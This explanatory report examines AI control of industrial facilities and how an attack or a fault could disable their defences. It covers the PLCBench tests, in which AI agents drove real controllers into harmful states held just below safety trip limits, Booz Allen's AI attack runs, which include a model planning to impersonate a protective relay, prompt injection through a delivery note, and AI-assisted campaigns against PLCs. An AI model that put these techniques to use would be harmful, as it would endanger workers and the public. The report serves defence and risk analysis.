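# AI systems that control physical facilities: how a compromise or fault could disable their defences

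## Facilities, their defences and where AI takes part in control

Factories, refineries, large buildings and guarded sites run on operational technology (OT), meaning programmable systems that monitor or change the physical world. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes industrial control, building management, fire control and physical access in its definition, so both pumps and electric door locks count as OT.

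Some control systems now include artificial intelligence, which is software that has learned its behaviour from data instead of only following rules that engineers wrote. In some plants the AI advises the operators, in others it changes settings, and in a few it moves valves without anyone approving each move. The same sites have defences, which are functions that detect, prevent or limit harm, such as an emergency shutdown, a gas alarm, a locked door or an air-defence radar. An attacker, a malfunction or a disturbed communication link could cause the AI to switch off a defence when people need it or trigger one unnecessarily.

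Most recorded attacks on facilities hit conventional controllers, with no AI in control. The AI deployments described below are trials and ordinary production, and none involves an attack.

### From sensor to actuator

The running example is an invented chemical store. A company keeps drums of flammable solvent in a locked building at the edge of its site. Gas detectors measure solvent vapour in the air, a fan draws the vapour out, cameras cover the yard, and electric locks secure the doors. An AI supervisor runs the ventilation and reads data from the detectors, cameras and locks.

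A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that repeats one short routine for as long as it has power, sits between the AI and the fan. *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark paper on AI agents and PLCs, divides the routine into input, computation and output. On each pass, or scan, the PLC reads the sensor values, evaluates its logic using stored state and the operators' settings, and sends new commands to the actuators, the parts that move or switch something. The physical process responds and the sensors measure the response, which the PLC reads on the next scan, forming a closed loop.

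Suppose the operators want to keep vapour below 10% of the lower explosive limit, the lowest concentration at which the vapour can ignite. A detector reads 14%, so the PLC speeds up the fan. Some minutes later the reading is 8% and the fan slows again. The logic behind this can be very simple. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) write in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* that such systems are usually controlled by static rules drawn from expert knowledge. Hysteresis controllers handle on-off decisions. They switch equipment on at one threshold and off at a lower one, so that it doesn't switch back and forth rapidly. PID controllers handle continuous decisions by weighting the present error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change.

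The PLC's output depends on readings, stored state and settings as well as on its program. An AI that can change only the setting could therefore leave the store full of vapour by raising the target from 10% to 60%, without altering the program.

### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort a site's equipment by its distance from the physical process. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies in seven countries used the model to classify uses of AI in their joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025). The table condenses their list of established and potential uses and adds the chemical store.

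| Level | What sits there | AI uses in the joint guidance | In the chemical store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of training data; spotting large deviations | Gas detectors, fan motor, cameras, locks |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state | Fan PLC, door controller |
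| 2, local supervisory | The software and screens through which operators see and adjust one process | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to operators | Operators' screen, AI supervisor |
| 3, site-wide supervisory | Production management, archives of readings | Predicting maintenance; recommendations to operators | Gas and door records |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Ordinary office IT | Workflow, threat detection, analysis of exported plant data | Orders, delivery notes, email |

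Almost all the uses in the AI column involve monitoring, predicting or recommending. The exception is level 1, where AI acts by balancing loads and holding a safe state. CISA and its partners also note that predictive machine learning typically works at levels 0 to 3, while large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots, typically work at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data exported from the plant.

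The supervisor of the chemical store departs from that practice. It is an AI agent, software in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, and it contains a language model that also reads delivery notes and maintenance tickets. The industrial deployments described below do not go this far, but researchers are exploring similar systems. *From Detection to Action* (2026) examines LLM agents that plan corrective control actions after a fault in a process plant, and ways to validate those plans before they are executed. It describes extensive training, simulation and validation as essential before plants adopt this kind of AI-driven autonomy.

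### Three families of defence

Process safety covers the equipment that keeps chemicals, pressure and heat from hurting people. The clearest example is the safety instrumented system (SIS), which uses separate sensors, logic and actuators to bring a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit.

Ordinary control runs continuously, and operators often change its settings. When it fails, somebody usually notices because a level or temperature starts to drift. An SIS compares a measurement with a limit, regardless of yield or energy use, and shuts a feed valve, vents a vessel or cuts power once the process passes that limit. It may go months without acting, so a fault in it can stay hidden until the plant needs it. Engineers therefore test it on a schedule. Plants also use interlocks, which are fixed rules that block or force an action while some condition holds, such as preventing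 drums from being filled while the fan is off.

In the chemical store, the SIS consists of two gas detectors of its own, a small logic unit and an emergency fan. When the gas concentration reaches 40% of the explosive limit, the SIS runs the fan at full speed and cuts power to the pump that fills the drums. The AI supervisor receives the detectors' readings but cannot change the 40% threshold.

(A terminological trap: on the broadest definition of AI, CISA and its partners count some safety instrumented systems as AI, because an algorithm automates the decision. Those systems follow fixed logic and learn nothing. The guidance concentrates on machine learning, LLMs and agents, and "AI" has that narrower sense here too.)

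Physical security covers locks, fences, cameras, intruder alarms and the guards who respond to them. The hazard is a person acting deliberately, who, unlike solvent vapour, can watch the defences and adapt to them.

Automated military defence uses a control loop much like the fan's. A radar detects and tracks an object, software classifies it, and a gun or missile engages it. Depending on the mode the crew has selected, either a person approves each engagement or the system fires unless someone stops it. Many of these systems use conventional programmed logic rather than AI.

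### How much an AI may do without approval

Control authority is the set of physical actions that a system can take without anyone else's approval. For AI, it is useful to distinguish between giving advice, changing settings and operating equipment, although vendors often don't separate these clearly in their descriptions.

An AI that only advises operators has no control authority. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* describes a pilot at the Port Arthur refinery in Texas, where a Honeywell product monitors a delayed coking unit, which turns heavy residue into lighter products. In early results, it forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before the alarms, and the operators decided what to do. At Evonik's sites in Marl and Antwerp, models built on more than a million pre-calculated simulations recommend operating conditions within seconds. Daily steam use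 in one distillation process was 6% lower on average after a dashboard based on such a model was introduced in late 2024, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. Operators still review the recommendations, and automatic transfer to the control system is in development.

An AI that only advises operators can still weaken a defence. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too much on an AI may miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

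An AI that changes settings acts on its own, but through a conventional controller. Lademann and colleagues describe an AI that runs a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. The network has two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. The AI learned by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, in this case in a simulator, and shifts towards those that earn the highest score. Every 180 seconds it picks one of three states for each of the four components, for example off or one of two temperature settings, which gives 81 possible combinations. It writes its choice to an interface on the programmable logic controller (PLC), and this choice overrides the standard rules. The PLC's local control still handles the pumps, valves and temperature regulation.

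If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank leaves the 45 to 85°C range used in production mode, the building automation system switches back to the old rules. The AI resumes control when the temperature returns to that range. The arrangement was stable in operation, but the AI performed significantly worse than in simulation. Google's AI for cooling its data centres also controls the machinery indirectly.

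The chemical store's supervisor has this middle degree of authority over the fan. It writes a target to the fan's PLC, which runs the fan to meet it. The supervisor has no authority over the doors. It can report that a lock is open and recommend that a guard check it, but only the guard can release a door remotely.

At the highest level of control, an AI operates equipment directly by choosing valve positions. The best-described example is an AI that controls a distillation column.

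### The column at Yokkaichi, and how far direct control has spread

ENEOS Materials needs pure butadiene to make synthetic rubber. At its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, most of the purification process was already automatic, but at one tower operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. They aimed to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, and the conventional controllers had not managed both at once.

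Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* gives the fullest account, based on a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS. (Yokogawa, which supplied the AI, sponsored the coverage.) Engineers first built a simulator from plant data and trained the AI on it. They checked its control actions and retrained it whenever its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months, operators reviewed each of the AI's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system, before the AI was given direct control of the valves.

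From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI ran the tower for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and the companies agreed on formal adoption in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the AI used 40% less steam than manual control and kept the tower stable as the outside temperature changed by about 40°C. Sakura reported in 2026 that the AI had worked for more than four years without problems traced to the model.

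Fixed rules limited the AI's commands. The existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active, and operators could switch the AI off and return to conventional control. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. The four good years at Yokkaichi are therefore evidence that reinforcement learning can run a narrow task well within such limits, but they do not show what would happen if an AI could influence the limits, because nobody there tried that. Nearly all of the record comes from the plant's owner and its supplier.

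Direct control has since reached larger units. ENEOS Corporation, the parent company, worked with the AI firm Preferred Networks on a different system for its Kawasaki refinery. The system has run a crude oil distillation unit there since January 2024, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World’s First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024). It tracks 24 key operating factors and adjusts 13 valves at the same time, according to Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world’s first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024). The unit has as many as 930 sensors to monitor. A butadiene extraction unit at Kawasaki is also in regular AI operation, according to ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

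In October 2025, several cooperating AI agents took over acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reported initial savings of 10 to 15% in steam and in amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, but a detailed evaluation was still under way. The plant's safety and interlock functions remained intact beneath the agents, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*.

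In the newest case, Honeywell (2026) introduced a control-room platform in June 2026 that makes recommendations and automated decisions. It has a live proof of concept at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, and commercial release is due in the third quarter. The agents at Yokkaichi and Fadhili optimise normal running, whereas Honeywell's are meant to detect abnormal situations and act on the operator's behalf before an alarm goes off. Alarms and alert operators have done this work until now, so the AI moves closer to the defences. The announcement does not specify which actions the platform may take without approval. A Borouge executive called the project the petrochemical industry's first AI autonomous operations, but this seems inconsistent with the use of AI on the butadiene tower at Yokkaichi, which suggests some caution about claims of "firsts" in this field.

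That makes at least four named sites by autumn 2026, one of them at the proof-of-concept stage. Companies need not announce such projects, so the true number is probably higher. Still, Lademann and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that real-world use of reinforcement learning in industrial energy systems remained limited and that most studies had not gone beyond simulation. AI has had direct control at some sites for years, but it seems to control selected process units rather than whole plants. None of these accounts describes an AI with authority over a safety instrumented system.

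### Failing off, failing on, and the door that must do both

A defence can fail by not acting when it should (a missed activation) or by acting when it should not (a spurious activation). For example, the emergency fan may not start when vapour builds up in the store, or a detector that has drifted may cause the fan to start and the pump to stop unnecessarily.

Setting the threshold to miss fewer hazards causes more false trips, and vice versa. A gas limit of 5% would catch nearly every leak but would also trip whenever someone opened a drum. At 80%, false trips would be rare, but the warning might come too late.

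Spurious activation is often the less harmful error in the store, where it loses staff an hour's work, but in air defence it can bring down a friendly or civilian aircraft. Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore real ones. If the store has one real leak in three years and one false alarm a month, the staff hear 36 false alarms for each true one, and may well have stopped responding by the time of the leak. CISA and its partners make the related point about AI that alarm errors add to operators' workload, distract them and can lead to further human error, so plant staff need to know how the rate of false positives compares with the rate of true ones.

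Designers also have to choose what a device does when it breaks or loses power. A fail-safe device goes to the state that protects people, while a fail-secure device stays locked or armed. The choice is easy for the pump in the store, because it stops when it loses power and then spills nothing. It is less obvious for fans, because full extraction clears vapour but the draught can feed a fire.

The store's door is an even harder case because it must open in a fire and stay shut against an intruder. An electromagnet that needs current to hold the door shut is fail-safe. If a fire burns through the cable, the door unlocks and people can get out, but a thief who cuts the power can get in. A bolt that needs current to retract is fail-secure, so cutting the power keeps the thief out but could trap a worker inside.

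Builders resolve the dilemma by making the door work differently on each side. On the inside, a push bar withdraws the bolt mechanically, without electricity, software or permission. On the outside, the lock is fail-secure. A worker can therefore leave whatever the state of the AI supervisor, the door controller or the power supply, and disabling them does not help an intruder get in. The drawback is that anyone already inside can walk out, including a thief with a drum on a trolley, and the store has only its cameras and a guard to deal with that.

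## The threat model: who or what could switch a defence on or off

A threat model lists who or what could harm a system, what each can access and what each would need to know. For the chemical store, it has to include a gas detector whose readings slowly drift, as well as thieves and hostile states, because vapour builds up in the same way whatever stops the fan.

An attacker needs access, meaning a way to get a command, a false reading, a file or a sentence to the controller or the AI. To cause a particular kind of harm, the attacker usually also needs process knowledge, an understanding of how the physical equipment will respond. Someone who can set the fan to any speed but doesn't know at what concentration the vapour ignites has access without process knowledge.

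### What each source of harm needs

A state can acquire both with time and money. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* describes fast16, a sabotage program that SentinelLabs uncovered, with core components dating from 2005. It spreads through Windows networks and quietly corrupts the results of engineering simulation software. Symantec found that one of its mechanisms works only when the simulated material reaches the density of uranium or plutonium compressed in a weapon, so few people outside a nuclear weapons programme could have written it.

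Other attackers with state links use much simpler methods. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe is affiliated with Iran has connected to exposed PLCs in American water, energy and government facilities. It uses the vendors' own configuration software and doesn't need to exploit a software flaw. There are no reports that AI was involved in either case.

Criminal groups mostly want a ransom, and they need to know little about the physical process to demand one. If they encrypt the computers that operators use to monitor a plant, the company may stop production because nobody can see what is happening. Activists want publicity. TwoNet, a pro-Russian group, claimed to have breached a European water treatment plant, but the plant was a decoy run by the security company Forescout. The intruders got in with a default password, disabled logs and alarms, and progressed to disruption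 in roughly 26 hours, according to Particle.news' *Pro-Russian Hacktivists Fooled by Water-Plant Honeypot, Forescout Reveals*. The decoy had no real water to contaminate, but the episode suggests that disabling an alarm takes less understanding than damaging the process it monitors.

An employee or contractor may already have access and knowledge of the process. The technician who tests the store's SIS can put it into bypass, a maintenance setting in which the detectors still measure but the logic no longer starts the emergency fan or stops the pump. The technician could leave it in bypass on purpose, out of resentment, or forget to switch it back when tired, with the same result.

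Suppliers have access to many sites because they maintain controllers remotely and send out updates. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency warn that owners who work with outside integrators may not realise their controllers are exposed. The firm that maintains the store's AI supervisor would have the same kind of access as these suppliers and could also change how the supervisor behaves.

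A faulty AI system could switch a defence on or off without a break-in, because the operators have already given it access. The AI supervisor, for example, writes the fan's target every day. CISA and its partners list the risks of putting AI into operational technology, including process models that drift over time and safety processes that get bypassed. Both can happen without an attacker.

### Seven routes to a defence

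The table lists the routes by which these sources of harm can reach a defence. The third column shows whether each route tends to switch the defence on or off, based on engineering judgement rather than incident counts.

| Route | What it changes | Likely error | In the chemical store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over a controller | Program, settings or outputs | Both | Someone stops the fan, raises its target or runs it needlessly |
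| Falsifying readings | The state of the process as the controller or AI sees it | Missed if the false value looks safe, spurious if it looks dangerous | A detector reports 4% while the air holds 30% |
| Tampering with the AI model | Training data, or the file that holds the trained model | Mostly missed | The supervisor ignores rising vapour under one rare condition |
| Instructing the AI through text | The task that the language model carries out | Both, within the AI's control authority | A delivery note contains an order to cut ventilation |
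| Disturbing links | Whether and when messages arrive | Missed if the receiver carries on, spurious if it trips on silence | The fan's PLC keeps an old target, or the guard loses the camera picture |
| Removing a shared service | Power, time or network for many devices | Both, sometimes at once | A power cut stops fans and cameras together |
| Malfunction | Any of the above, with nobody intending it | Both | A detector drifts, a fan bearing seizes or the model no longer fits the site |

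Model tampering and instruction through text are possible only where a facility uses an AI model. Instruction through text is called prompt injection, in which a language model reads text placed in its material and follows it as an instruction. The other routes are older than AI, but they can now also start at an AI supervisor, because it collects readings from the whole store and can change the fan's setting.

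Compromising the supervisor by any single route is not enough to cause a fire. If an attacker takes it over and raises the vapour target from 10% to 60%, the SIS still steps in at 40%, because it has its own detectors. The attacker would need a second route, perhaps the technician's bypass, to defeat the SIS.

A more careful attacker would choose a target of 35%. The SIS, though working correctly, would not trip because the reading would stay below its limit, and the store would run for weeks with more than three times the intended vapour. Air near an open drum can hold far more solvent than air at the detector, so a reading of 35% does not guarantee that the whole room is safe.

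Power is different because several defences may depend on it. If one cable feeds both fans, cutting it stops both the ordinary and the emergency ventilation. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one event defeats several supposedly independent defences. The pump also stops, so no more solvent flows, but any that has already spilled keeps evaporating. A loss of accurate time is less serious, though it could make the outside lock follow its daytime schedule at night, if the door controller has one. It would also leave later investigators with gas and door records whose times don't match.

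Most ways of opening the door require a person to act. The supervisor cannot release it, so a poisoned delivery note could at most cause the supervisor to tell the guard that a driver is waiting and recommend letting them in. Whether the guard does so depends on how often they have found such recommendations correct.

An attacker can also exploit spurious activations directly. If someone feeds the SIS a false high reading at two o'clock every morning, the readings do no damage, but after a fortnight the night staff may bypass the system themselves. A single false alarm in the daytime sends the workers out through the push-bar door, and a thief can get in by catching the door before it closes.

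### The case that ignorance protects plants

How likely any of this is depends partly on how many people could do it, and AI might affect that number even at a site that has no AI of its own. AI was the attacker or the attacker's tool in the three laboratory tests below and in the Monterrey and Siemens campaigns. The other attacks described alongside them have no reported AI role, and no account mentions an AI controlling the equipment under attack.

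The argument for calm is that few recorded attacks have reached machinery. Kaspersky ICS CERT, the industrial security team of a company that sells security software, collected roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most were phishing, backdoors and ransomware, and only a handful reached machinery. Its researchers described many of the attempts to interfere with automation as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security, which summarised the collection, concludes that knowledge of the machinery is scarce. Few people know which command will break a plant, even though anyone can send one to an exposed controller.

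It seems that many people probe industrial devices over the Internet but hardly anyone tries to change anything on them. Between September and November 2025, the security company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices, aimed at 14,426 addresses in 70 countries. The attempts to write data all came from one machine. Cato's figures don't show whether the others didn't know how to write data, were being cautious or had no interest in doing so.

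Help Net Security bases its conclusion mainly on a contrast between two attacks on Israeli targets. The intruders who destroyed a food producer's refrigeration compressors knew which valve positions would flood the compressors with liquid. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at water treatment and desalination plants, deleted itself because of a logic error in the check meant to recognise its targets. Even without that error it would have failed, because the function meant to raise chlorine and pressure only added text to a configuration file.

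The developers of ZionSiphon evidently knew that too much chlorine and pressure would do harm, but they failed at programming and at the protocols that industrial controllers use. AI models are skilled at both. If attackers have lacked code as well as engineering knowledge, AI could remove part of the obstacle by supplying the code alone.

### PLCBench: 240 runs on real controllers

*PLCBench*, published in August 2026, is the most careful measurement of this. Researchers at Zhejiang University, Xi'an Jiaotong University and the University of Bristol connected four real commercial PLCs, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to computer simulations of four processes: a tank with a controlled level, a heated process, a tank with linked level and temperature, and a set of four linked tanks. Because the plants were simulated, there was no risk of a tank bursting.

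In each run, an AI agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, regular updates on it and a harmful state to bring about, such as a temperature above 130°C. The researchers withheld the PLC's protocol, its program and the list of what each stored value did. The agent had 100 actions and one hour. The harmful state had to last 30 continuous seconds to count as a sustained physical effect. A program with fixed rules judged this from independent recordings, so an agent could not earn credit by claiming success.

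The researchers also checked the test bench by running each combination of PLC and process for the full hour with no agent, and it never drifted into the harmful state. They then used a script that the agents never saw to show that the state was reachable, so an agent's failure to reach it was not due to a faulty test bench.

Five models attempted every combination three times, which makes 240 runs, and 75 of them (31%) produced the sustained effect. The losses came at two places:

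| Stage reached | Runs out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's service | 191 |
| Read valid data from it | 142 |
| Wrote a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Held a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Ninety-eight runs ended before the agent had read anything valid, almost all of them on two controllers. On the Beckhoff device, agents found the service in all 60 runs but could read from it in only 12. On the Mitsubishi device, they found the service in only 12 runs but read from it each time. When the researchers replaced the four PLCs with a software controller that used one common protocol, all 60 runs got as far as changing a process value. Unfamiliar protocols therefore hindered the agents, but the researchers consider that this obstacle is weakening and advise against relying on it as a defence.

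Of the 142 runs that read data, 137 went on to change something the process used. The researchers had deliberately left the controllers writable, so this result is informative about plants where nobody has restricted writing, but much less informative about well-configured ones.

The remaining 62 failures were physical. The agent changed a relevant value, but the control logic counteracted the change, or the agent overshot or could not manage two linked quantities at once. In a comparison on two of the PLCs, agents that saw more of the process's internal state achieved the full effect with 64% of their relevant writes, against 44% for those with the ordinary view. Detailed readings that help an operator therefore also help an intruder with write access.

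Success rates varied widely across the five models. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs and at least once in all 16 combinations. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 15 runs, Kimi K2.7 in 9, Sonnet 5 in 8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 5. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value, while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 97. Some of the low scores may reflect unwillingness rather than inability, because the researchers counted explicit refusals as failed runs.

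Each simulated plant had protective logic, and the way agents got past it resembles the 35% target in the store. The single tank began its forced recovery at 90% full, while the harmful state began at 85%. The heated process tripped above 135°C, while the harmful state began at 130°C. In the tank with linked level and temperature, the recovery logic opened and closed the right valves but did not change the heater setting. An agent could often reach its goal without disabling anything, by keeping the plant in a harmful state that did not trigger the protection. The researchers did not establish that every successful run stayed below the trip. They also set these limits themselves, and the gap may be smaller in a real plant.

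Every agent in the study started after the break-in, with a working network connection to the PLC and no operator watching or able to intervene. But the rules barred agents from reprogramming or stopping the controller, which a real attacker could try. The result is best read as a measure of what AI can do once somebody has let it reach an unprotected controller. The study does not estimate how often that will happen.

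### Two tests from companies that sell defences

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting and technology company, included the break-in in its test. It built an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant in Chantilly, Virginia, with hundreds of devices, real controllers, a supervisory system, a motor drive and a robotic arm. It published the results on 6 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that AI models met all eight of the company's attack objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

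The company has not named the two models. Help Net Security writes that they received only the boundaries of the networks to search. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that they also received general directions and had to stop for human approval before exploiting any flaw or causing any physical effect.

In one of the tests, a model came across a defence, a protective relay that trips a circuit breaker when it senses an electrical fault. The relay was sending out a request that nothing answered. The model marked it as safety-critical and planned how to pose as the missing partner, which under the right conditions could have given it control, but it did not go beyond planning. In another test, a model reached a gateway in the supervisory system that already had trusted connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the model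 had identified. From there it could have sent commands to the controllers while changing what the operators saw. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, rightly points out that the model inferred this ability and that nobody showed a real operator being deceived.

Ordinary protections sometimes worked. Firewalls and separated networks slowed or blocked some actions, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and on one run a local setting prevented a remote start of the motor. The models often found a way around these protections. They relied mainly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, so their advantage over a skilled human engineer was speed.

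The figure of eight out of eight counts goals rather than attempts, and Booz Allen chose the goals and built the plant. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 assessments of OT security, and it promoted another report on AI attackers in the same announcement as a defensive product. The results may still be correct, but until someone independent repeats them, they show only that such a chain of steps is possible, not how reliably it works.

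In September 2026, Forescout, which ran the decoy water plant, tested the narrower skill of adapting an exploit to another device. An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to make a device run an attacker's code, and it usually works on only one model of device. Forescout's researchers already had a working exploit for one WAGO controller, and they used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to adapt it to a similar controller without the controller's source code. The work took eight hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in AI fees, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*.

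The people guiding the model did a good part of the work, steering it away from dead ends and false leads. Cybersecurity Dive reports that significant hurdles remain before anyone could repeat the attack without human guidance. *$536 and 8 Hours* (Paganini, 2026) adds that code the AI wrote later accidentally destroyed the controller for good. That would be a failure for an attacker who wanted covert control, but it might suit one who only wanted to silence a gas alarm, unless the designers had made the alarm's failure trigger a separate alert.

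### AI in two real campaigns

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies, using Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, examined that intrusion. Claude wrote the attacker's main tool, a 17,000-line script, and revised it during the intrusion.

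An attacker looking for data to steal from a water utility was using Claude, which independently identified a gateway to the industrial side of the network as a potentially critical target, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*. The attacker then had Claude try lists of likely passwords against the gateway, but these failed because the utility had chosen decent passwords. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever saw what lay behind the gateway, and it found no new technique for attacking control systems.

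The campaign against Siemens controllers may be more serious, but the public knows less about it. In their August 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA report that attackers search the Internet for exposed or poorly protected PLCs and target them with AI-generated scripts that look like ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory and program. The most frequent targets are in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

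The most important detail for defences is that the targeted models include Siemens' F-series safety controllers, which plants use for functions such as emergency stops. The agencies list manipulation of interlocks and emergency shutdowns as a possible consequence, but do not report that it has happened in this campaign. The TRITON attack on a safety system in 2017 had already shown that such manipulation was possible. The agencies judge that the attackers are probably exploring sites and refining their tools in preparation for later disruption, and the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing. The advisory does not identify the attackers. It gives no figures to support its claim that AI has "dramatically" reduced the expertise and time involved, but the claim is consistent with what Forescout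 and Booz Allen saw.

### What an attacker still has to supply

These results suggest that AI can now supply much of the programming and protocol knowledge that ZionSiphon's developers lacked. The better models can also steer a process they have never seen into a given state by changing a value and watching what happens. This ability used to be a large part of process knowledge, and GPT 5.5's 38 successes out of 40 suggest that anyone with a good model and a connection to a writable controller now has it.

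None of the tests measured whether an AI system could choose which physical state to aim for. PLCBench gave its agents the target temperature or level. Booz Allen's models moved a robotic arm but did not have to work out which movement would injure someone. At Monterrey, Claude recognised that an industrial gateway was important. Knowing that a gateway leads to pumps is far less than knowing how a city's water supply fails, although Help Net Security takes this as a sign that AI has gained the missing ability.

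How much an attacker's ignorance protects a site depends on how obvious the site's dangers are. The intruders at the Israeli food plant had to know something about compressors that most people don't, so a plant like that gains some time. The chemical store gains almost none, because the hazard is printed on the drums and anyone can guess that less ventilation means more vapour.

Even the subtle plants may lose that advantage. Kaspersky's researchers expect the knowledge to leak, because industrial firms now ask public AI models about their engineering problems and somebody may later use the information that has accumulated there. No case supports this forecast yet, and it depends on whether the providers train their models on those conversations.

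Gaining access remains the clearest obstacle for attackers in the evidence so far. PLCBench provided access from the start, the Monterrey attacker never gained it, and the attackers in the Siemens campaign look for owners who have left their systems open. Attackers don't need AI to find such owners. In the six months to October 2026, they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed any of those incidents to AI.

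## What recorded attacks on control systems did to defences

An attacker who gets into a control system can stop production without touching the defences. In the cases below, the attack also reached the defences, either because the attackers targeted them or because a defence ran on the same equipment as everything else. As far as the public accounts show, conventional systems rather than AI controlled the facilities in every case. The most specific claim that AI helped an attacker concerns a food plant in Israel.

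### TRITON and the Saudi safety controllers

In 2017, attackers reprogrammed the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refining and petrochemical company in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, known as TRITON, TRISIS or HatMan, worked on one model of Triconex, a controller that Schneider Electric makes for safety instrumented systems.

The attackers had entered the company's office network by May 2017 through a badly configured firewall, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022). They stole administrators' passwords, moved into the industrial network and reached the workstation from which engineers programmed the safety controllers. Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems* explains that such a path often exists because engineers connect the safety system, which may otherwise run on its own, to a Windows computer for updates and maintenance. The chemical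 store has the same weakness, since the technician's laptop can probably change the SIS's 40% limit even though the AI supervisor cannot.

On 2 June the malware accidentally tripped one controller, and the refinery stopped. Schneider Electric's engineers blamed a mechanical failure, the plant restarted after a week, and the attackers stayed in the network for two more months. On the evening of 4 August they loaded a newer version onto one controller and copied it to others within several hours. Six controllers then began a safety shutdown, which closed the refinery for ten days but caused no physical damage. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, which is less than $100,000 a day and seems low for a refinery.

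According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the attackers designed TRITON to stop the safety systems from working while everything appeared normal, so they probably weren't trying to cause a shutdown. These claims are allegations from an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence research institute. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, had already hidden damage behind normal-looking readings.

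The plant stopped safely because each controller compares the program code held by its redundant processing units. If the copies differ, the controller cannot determine which is correct, so it treats the mismatch as a fault and brings the process to a safe state. On 4 August the copies failed this comparison. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the mismatch to bugs in the malware. TRITON could switch off a different self-check, which looks for changes to the controller's built-in software, but the comparison between processors still worked.

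The attack on the plant's ability to shut down therefore caused an unnecessary shutdown. The fail-safe design was partly responsible, because a controller built to keep running after an internal disagreement might have done so despite the same bug. But the design detected a problem only because the attackers had made a mistake in their code. Without the bug, the code could have stayed in the controllers until the plant needed them.

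Nobody has established what the attackers planned to do next. Security Affairs reported that FireEye, whose Mandiant team responded to the incident, judged with moderate confidence that the attackers were developing a way to cause physical damage and that they shut the plant down by accident. In *TRISIS Takeaways*, the malware analyst Jimmy Wylie supports this by arguing that anyone who only wanted a shutdown had simpler ways to cause one and didn't need to hide software in a controller. He thinks the attackers probably meant to combine TRITON with an attack on the ordinary control system. In the chemical store, that would mean disabling the SIS and then raising the fan's vapour target to 60%.

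According to the FBI, the attackers got back into a file server after the August shutdown and collected information on how the plant had responded. They may have wanted to learn from the failure. None of these accounts mentions AI in the plant or among the attackers' tools.

### What the key could and could not stop

Triconex controllers have a physical key switch that lets them accept new programs in the PROGRAM position and makes them refuse new programs in the RUN position. TRITON could install itself only with the switch at PROGRAM, according to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, a US government advisory. If the switch had been at RUN and the key locked away, the attack as built would have failed.

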